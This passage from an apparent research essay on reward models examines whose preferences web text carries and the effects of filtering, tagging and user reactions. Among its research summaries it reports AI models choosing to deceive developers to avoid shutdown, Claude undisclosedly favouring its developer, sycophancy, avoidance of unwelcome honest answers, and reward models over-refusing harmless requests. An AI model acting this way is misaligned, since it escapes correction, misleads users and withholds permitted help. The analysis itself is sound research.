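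Elle scored every possible answer to a question and converted the scores into shares with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula for more than two options. Suppose a reward model scores the answers "agree", "unsure" and "disagree" as 2, 1 and 0. The shares are then about 67%, 24% and 9%. If 50%, 30% and 20% of respondents gave these answers, turning one set of shares into the other would require moving answers an average of 0.28 steps along the scale. The largest possible average is 2 steps, so the alignment is 1 − 0.28/2, or 0.86.

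On PRISM, where Elle used a different measure of distance, alignment with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver reward model to 0.930 for Pythia 7B. A high figure may mean only that a model's scores are close together. In the example, a model that scored all three answers equally would give each a share of 33%, and its alignment would be 0.85.

On the Pew questions, the reward models matched largely the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and near zero for citizenship (0.05).

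This doesn't show that the models learned the values of Southerners. The models tended to match people with more extreme political views less well, which could happen if the models' scores were close to neutral and so resembled any group with evenly divided opinions. Three of the seven reward models came from OpenAssistant, so agreement among the seven is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unrelated. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may differ.

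Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups, for example by adding a description of a person to the prompt. This had very little effect, and most models matched a group better without the description. Similarly, adding personal details didn't improve GPT-5.4's predictions. Developers probably can't make a reward model represent a particular group just by naming that group.

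The survey results don't show whether the shared ranking of groups comes from the web text used to train the base models, from the annotators, or from the way Elle turns scores into opinions. Testing the base models on the same questions would help separate these explanations.

### Stated and revealed preferences in language models

The life-story study collected only hypothetical choices from people and GPT-5.4. Economists distrust such stated preferences because people may say relationships matter most and then take the job with the longest hours. Several researchers have looked for a similar gap between language models' stated preferences and their actual choices.

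In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about a general principle, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then described a specific case, such as a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one. Across 23 principles, the probability that a model followed a principle changed by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the cases were hypothetical, so the models' answers to them were arguably just more detailed stated preferences.

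The size of the gap between the values a model states and the choices it makes also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, when asked directly and when choosing in described dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time, and about 0.7 when it could answer "depends" or "equal" to the direct questions. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below because too few definite choices remained.

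Forcing a model to choose can create a ranking where the model has no stable preference. Reward models have the same problem because they score every answer and so rank almost every pair, even pairs that P* would not rank.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models to diagnose a disease in patients, rule it out, or defer the decision. They inferred how much each model weighed a missed disease against a false alarm from its decisions and its estimates of the probability of disease. They also asked each model to report these weights. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the reported weights matched 24% of its decisions, while the inferred weights matched 82%. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 55% and 61%. The inferred weights had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those decisions. Even so, 24% is a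 poor match, and a developer who asks a model what it values may get a misleading answer.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing real choices by making 20 models carry out whichever task they picked. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Someone who asks whether his business plan is hopeless may need the honest answer most, so this preference could work against users' considered values.

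Other preferences are harder to connect with anyone's values. The models generally disliked real estate tasks and preferred questions that led to the kind of text they wrote when given free time. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. If so, some of a model's preferences may not reflect those of its annotators, its developers or the people who wrote its training text. But web text has many indirect effects on a model, so the lack of an obvious explanation is only weak evidence that people's preferences had no influence.

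### Copied mistakes

To learn people's preferences from descriptions of what they do, a model needs to recognize when a choice reveals a preference and when it is a mistake. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested both abilities in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B in *Mimicry Without Understanding*.

One study used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and the models were told that one Tenit was worth exactly one Tana. In one experiment, the models were also told that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which suggests a liking for Tenits. In another, they were told that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which reveals no such liking, since anyone who wants more money would choose the 12. Yet the models favored the currency people had chosen about as strongly in the second experiment as in the first. In every session, GPT-4o wrote that people preferred that currency.

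The models misinterpreted the choice even though they knew the rejected option, which web text usually leaves out.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then tested loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. When they described to the models an experiment in which people had turned down many favorable bets, the models also became more reluctant to bet. It made no difference whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43, although a small sample is much weaker evidence of what people in general prefer.

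In the last test, the models read summaries of scientific papers that treat loss aversion as a bias. One paper reported that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, and another reported a ratio of 1.07. GPT-4o's own ratio was about 1.79 after reading the first summary and 1.04 after reading the second, compared with 1.09 when it read neither. Qwen's ratio shifted in the same direction, but much less.

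The instructions probably explain part of this result. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models to answer using only the information provided, which a model could reasonably have read as a request to choose as the people in the paper did. They also put the papers in the prompt instead of training the models on them, and both models are now old. The test shows that a model may copy a behavior even when the text calls it a bias, but it doesn't show how often this happens when models learn from web text. Still, it is a reason to doubt that regret and criticism on the web will correct for the behavior they describe.

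## Ways to change whose preferences the reward model carries

A developer who doesn't want a reward model to favor insults or loan advertisements can filter the text it learns from. Economists similarly leave out suspect choices, but they do so because the chooser probably misunderstood the options, whereas a text filter removes pages based on their content. A filter for harmful content would remove a deliberate insult but keep a kind guide to dementia care that mistakenly gives the wrong dose.

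The experiments on filtering, rewriting and tagging all measured language models, not reward models. Reward models keep some of their base model's values, so the effects may carry over to them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Removing, rewriting and tagging text

Filtering training data can remove knowledge from a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, and their other abilities didn't suffer. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a similar filter. It cut a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about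 a third of its advantage over chance.

Removing a tendency is harder. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm and trained models on different versions of the text. They tuned each model to refuse harmful requests, trained it further on grade-school mathematics, and then measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
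|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | about 8% |

Keeping only the safest pages made things worse. Maini and colleagues suggest this happened because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

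Rewriting the web pages helped, but it changes whose text the reward model learns from. One original page shows a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with a caption and an invitation to comment. In the rewritten version, a child has seen the picture and a parent explains the history of racism behind it. The language model Llama 3.1 8B wrote that conversation from the researchers' instructions, so any preferences it contains aren't those of the person who posted the postcard.

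The warning tags are special tokens inside harmful passages. A model that has learned where they occur can avoid continuations likely to lead to one. The idea builds on *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, in which Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict web text together with a preference score for it. Their method reduced undesirable content by up to a factor of ten and worked much better than ordinary training followed by correction. Timing also mattered for Maini and colleagues, who found that about 30% of harmful requests succeeded when they introduced the tags only during the final tuning.

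Tagging seems promising for impulsive text, such as an insult, because it attaches a judgment to the words themselves. A continuation comparison rewards the insult and the next day's apology separately, each as the true ending of its own page.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or following a set of principles. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) later found a partial exception in *Alignment Pretraining*. They removed most discussion of AI from the training text and asked the models what an AI assistant would do in dilemmas. The share of misaligned choices, such as deceiving the developers to avoid a shutdown, fell from 45% to 31%. This tendency may be closer to a fact than most, since the models were predicting how AI systems behave and the unfiltered text included many stories of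 AI behaving badly.

Adding text worked better than removing it. When about 1% of the training text was artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems, the share of misaligned choices fell to 9%. Those documents described situations like the ones in the test, but the share also fell on questions without matching documents, from 40% to 6%. After identical tuning and with a prompt asking for good behavior, the share was 34% for the model trained without the added documents and 9% for the model trained with them.

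*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about values. The researchers wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an AI assistant, and had a language model comment on about a tenth of the training documents in light of those principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and appeared partway through a document, in the assistant's voice. The researchers then used the trained models' choices in moral dilemmas to infer how those models ranked 16 values.

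Models that saw the comments from the start of training ranked truthfulness and justice first. Models trained without comments ranked learning and creativity first, as did a model whose developers had filtered out the harmful documents. Adding comments only in the last stage of pretraining didn't change that ranking. This is in some tension with the results of Tice and colleagues, who got most of their benefit from documents added in the last tenth of training. The two studies measured different things, and neither repeated its training runs many times, so it is too early to say when a developer has to intervene.

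The benefit in moral dilemmas also depended on later training that matched the comments. Most of the benefit disappeared with ordinary tuning data. A developer who tunes such a base model on human comparisons written in another style might therefore lose what the comments had added.

Filters for harm do little about producer incentives, since a polite sales page is harmless by most definitions. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents might help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes doing this to target unwanted abilities, but the same method could perhaps delete the calculator recommendations from the page about the 24-by-48-foot room and keep the answer.

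### The preferences of whoever sets the filter

In all these experiments, someone decided what counts as harmful or well-behaved. Minder and colleagues' models moved towards the values in a constitution the researchers had chosen. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes adding documents that associate compassion with good outcomes. Many people would welcome both changes, but neither shows what web authors wanted.

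Different organizations would select different training text. Stranisci and colleagues ran three moderation models on 257,210 web sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged. Of the sentences each model labeled unsafe, Meta's model put 69% under intellectual property or privacy, while a model built on an academic list of harms put 75% under toxicity or the way people were represented. Alibaba's model put 23% under politically sensitive topics, a category that a developer in another country might not use at all. These models normally screen chatbots' conversations, but a developer could use any of them to select training text, and each would select different text.

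*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, points out that a list of banned words can remove particular facts, while a filter based on a language model can remove a viewpoint. It gives the example of a "mainstream values corpus" that the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, developed for training AI models. The same software can filter out contempt for minorities or criticism of a government.

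A standard is easier to dispute when it is published. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes example answers and preference pairs for training, based on a stated framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law. Experts then compared the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. Users who reject the framework at least know what it is, but nobody can say what standard is behind a filter that favors pages resembling Reddit links.

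Even an open standard can have unintended effects. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, found that training models to express certain values could also make them more validating and sycophantic, so training a model to be kind may also teach it to flatter.

Developers may also find fewer practical reasons to filter. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models with enough training benefit from text usually considered poor. If developers respond by filtering less, more impulsive and commercial writing will reach the models, and those who still remove it will have to justify doing so on grounds other than test scores.

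### Keeping the source with the text

A developer could keep a page and record where it came from, when it appeared and whom it addressed, instead of deleting it. Current records mostly describe content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, adult content and sensitive personal data. Maini and colleagues propose a "data safety report card" for every dataset, showing how its pages score for harm and how often phrases from 14 harmful categories occur. A lender's page and a debt charity's page could score the same on both measures, so the card may not distinguish between these sources.

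If each text is labeled with its source, the developer could use the differences between sources. Suppose someone asks about a short-term loan. "Apply today" follows such questions with probability 0.03 on lenders' pages and 0.001 on charities' pages, while "compare the total cost" follows with probability 0.002 on lenders' pages and 0.02 on charities' pages. If the charities' endings count as chosen and the lenders' as rejected, the ideal score for an ending is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its charity probability to its lender probability. That gives −3.4 for "apply today" and 2.3 for "compare the total cost".

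Developers can also change whose preferences the reward model carries by choosing the rejected endings, since that choice helps set the reward. This directly addresses the incentives of the people who produce the text, but nobody seems to have tested it on reward models. It also works only as well as the developer's judgment of whom to trust. A developer could misjudge a charity, for example, because some charities take money from lenders.

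Recording dates and audiences would help less with impulsive writing, since neither shows whether a writer had misread the post she was answering. More detailed records would also conflict with removing personal data. Removing duplicates also changes whose preferences count, because it leaves only one copy of an insult that a hundred people quoted and one copy of a recipe that a hundred people shared.

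### Learning from users' reactions

Users are missing from web text, but they react when a chatbot answers them. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such reactions. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to classify what users wrote after each answer in a public collection of conversations. In a sample of 10,000, 82% of these messages expressed no clear opinion of the answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

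They dropped the neutral cases and gave the others a label from 1 (the user rejects the answer) to 4 (the user is clearly satisfied). Correcting an error counts as 2, and engaging with the answer as 3. The reward model learns the probability that the label y is above each level, and the score is the expected label:

score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score can be interpreted without comparing it to another answer's score.

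The final dataset had 186,000 reactions. The larger of the two reward models trained on it scored 86.0% on RewardBench, while the best conventional model scored 95.1%. But on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can choose the correct answer over one with a more attractive style, it scored 69.7% and the conventional models scored at most 62.8%. Collecting the same number of reactions from ten times as many users also produced better reward models. These results are good evidence that ordinary users' reactions contain useful judgments, and using them includes people whom web text leaves out.

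The reactions also bring back the problem of impulse. Suppose a man who needs $400 by Friday asks a chatbot for a lender. It tells him what the loan would cost and suggests a credit union, and he types "useless, just tell me where to apply". He may be grateful for the advice in two months, but the conversation will be over by then and the answer will still have a label of 1.

Peng and colleagues encountered this problem with refusals. Users often complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request, so the researchers used gpt-oss-120b to look for unjustified complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. Without the corrections, the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

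In the same table, accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should beat a refusal, fell from 97.0% without the corrections to 72.0% with them. The researchers don't emphasize this drawback. A few hundred labels moved the reward model a long way from what users wanted in the moment towards what another AI model classified as safe. That shift is probably right for dangerous requests, but for harmless ones the users' preference for a helpful answer was reasonable.

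Counting engagement as approval is risky too. A user who asks three more questions may be fascinated, or may still be confused by the first answer. A chatbot trained on this signal could learn to keep people talking.

### Helping people reflect first

Another approach is to change the conditions under which people judge. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose that algorithms act as thought partners. They take the term "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls and use it for the choice a person would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. If D is the person's actual choice and D* is that considered choice, the error is

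ε = D − D*

Someone who saves 3% of her pay but would save 8% on reflection has an error of −5 percentage points. Relying on revealed preference assumes such errors are about zero, a policy that pushes everyone to save more assumes they all point the same way, and recommendation systems assume they average out among similar people. Ludwig and colleagues want to allow for errors that differ from person to person, so the adviser has to find out what each person wants.

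They modeled their approach on Save More Tomorrow, a savings program in which employees could talk to a financial consultant. Of those who did, 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% chose to do so at their next pay raise, and 16% didn't raise them. A single default would have given all of them the same plan.

The trials Ludwig and colleagues cite support parts of their proposal. In New York, 47% of people with a summons for a minor offense failed to appear in court, and a clearer form reduced this by 7 percentage points. In a randomized trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers, training that included a simulator with feedback on their decisions reduced the use of non-lethal force by 23%. But the court form involved no algorithm, and neither trial measured whether people had come closer to choices they would endorse. The researchers also asked a language model to simplify the summons.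 The result is easier to read, but they didn't test it on people who had to appear in court. Nobody has yet trained a reward model on judgments that people made with this kind of help.

Ludwig and colleagues suggest measuring a choice's stability to tell whether it is considered. Researchers would show a random sample of people the same decision with different wording and suggestions, and see who changes their mind. A developer could do this with annotators and give less weight to comparisons where their answers change. The developer would also have to test what annotators understand, because a stable choice can still be based on a mistake. A borrower who thinks that 10% a month means 10% a year may make the same choice however the decision is worded.

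The thought partner can introduce its own preferences. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that an "AI bubble" would burst when a user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the company was OpenAI. Claude mostly didn't disclose this influence. If annotators reflect with such an assistant, the reward model may learn the assistant's views as if they were the annotators' considered judgment.

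*Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes using people's higher-order preferences, or preferences about what to want, at several stages of training. This could help with the smart pantry owner who wants to stop wanting Doritos, but someone still has to decide why the higher-order preference should take priority.

### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, rather than people's preferences. They think the people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms. Similarly, we expect pharmacists to follow rules that customers, doctors and the public have reason to accept, rather than satisfy whichever desire a customer expresses most strongly or copy what most people say about medicines.

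Agreed norms solve some problems that preferences can't. A norm of honesty forbids a chatbot to tell a story about moving for work as its own experience, even if readers love the story. A norm can also protect people outside the conversation, such as a stranger whom a user wants help insulting. Agreed norms also make it less urgent to know whose preferences web text contains, because the text would mainly teach the model what words such as "honest" and "cruel" mean, and the norms would determine how to use that knowledge.

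Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think a single number is too simple to describe what people value, because some values may have no common scale. A richer reward model might score accuracy and kindness separately. Suppose one answer gets 3 for accuracy and 1 for kindness, and another gets 2 for each. The model could then rank neither above the other overall, as P* would when a person's choices conflict. But training normally needs one number, so a developer who uses these scores has to choose weights or use a norm to decide which value comes first.

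The best argument for using preferences is that they can show where designers are wrong. Ludwig and colleagues, who criticize naive revealed preference, stress that people know things about their own lives that nobody else does. An employee who refuses to save more may be spending the money on visits to aging parents. An expert panel that wrote the norm "encourage saving" would score her decision as a mistake, and she would have no way to object if the reward model used only that norm. Agreement among everyone affected would protect her, but more than a billion people use AI, and any real negotiation will leave most of them out.

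Norms therefore seem best suited to setting limits, such as honesty about costs, while preferences seem best suited to choosing among the answers within those limits. If many informed users keep rejecting answers that a norm requires, developers should treat that as evidence against the norm.

### A worked design

Suppose a developer wants to use a reward foundation pretrained partly on web text in a chatbot that answers questions about money. The developer should first record each page's website, date, and intended audience, whether the publisher sells something related to the advice, and whether AI probably wrote the page. The record should also include each filter's decision, where the procedure cut the page, and where the rejected endings came from. To protect privacy, it can describe writers by category instead of by name. The developer should also show a sample of the deleted pages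 to people from the groups those pages mention, who can say what the filters got wrong.

The developer then trains four versions of the reward model.

| Version | Web text | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | What the starting model and human comparisons contribute |
| B | All selected pages | The effect of adding web text |
| C | No pages from sellers | The effect of removing sellers |
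| D | As many pages as C, removed at random | The effect of having less text |

All four versions start from the same language model and are later trained on the same human comparisons, with at least three runs each. Version D matters because training on less data can itself change a model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compares ways of cleaning a tuning dataset. On three of four models, deleting half the data at random led to more misalignment than any other option, including leaving the data unchanged.

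Running four versions of this stage is practical, since Fan and colleagues used only 11 million tokens. Varying the base model's text takes far more computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on high-end processors, so a developer would probably have to use small models to study the effects of that text. A screen that takes less computing may help with the human comparisons. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted from a preference dataset alone how it would change a model's values, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. Developers still need to test any filter by training a model. Chen and colleagues' filter failed when they added, as a second check, the classifier that had been most accurate on artificial examples.

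Before training, the developer sets aside entire websites, because pages from one site often share text. The developer also sets aside test questions that nobody uses to choose a training recipe. For each question, writers prepare several answers of similar length and tone that all fit it equally well. For the man who needs $400 by Friday, the answers are an explanation of the total cost and the alternatives, advice to take the money and stop worrying, and a recommendation for a particular lender. Because all of them fit, a reward model that has learned only coherence should show no consistent preference among them.

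People who have taken out such loans then judge the answers twice, first immediately and again a week later. Before the second judgment, they see the full costs and take a short quiz to check that they understand them. They then choose under two different wordings, and if their choices differ between the wordings, the developer records the answers as unranked. Both the immediate and the later choices are worth keeping, because the later ones are better informed but shouldn't necessarily override the first on matters of taste.

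Suppose this leaves 240 questions on which most people's immediate choice differs from their informed one. If a reward model scores the informed choice higher on half of them, that percentage has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference between two versions' percentages has a standard error of up to about 4.6 points. So if version C scores 55% and version D 50%, removing the sellers may have had no effect. A 15-point difference would be hard to explain by chance.

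The developer should run these tests before and after adding the human comparisons, because differences between base models can remain even after tens of thousands of comparisons. It should also have each version pick the best of 32 answers from the chatbot, since selection exposes errors that an average hides. It should report the results separately for borrowers with different incomes. The developer should write down the rule for using the model before anyone sees the scores. If version B recommends the lender clearly more often than version A, the developer should leave out the web text, even if including it raises the score on RewardBench.
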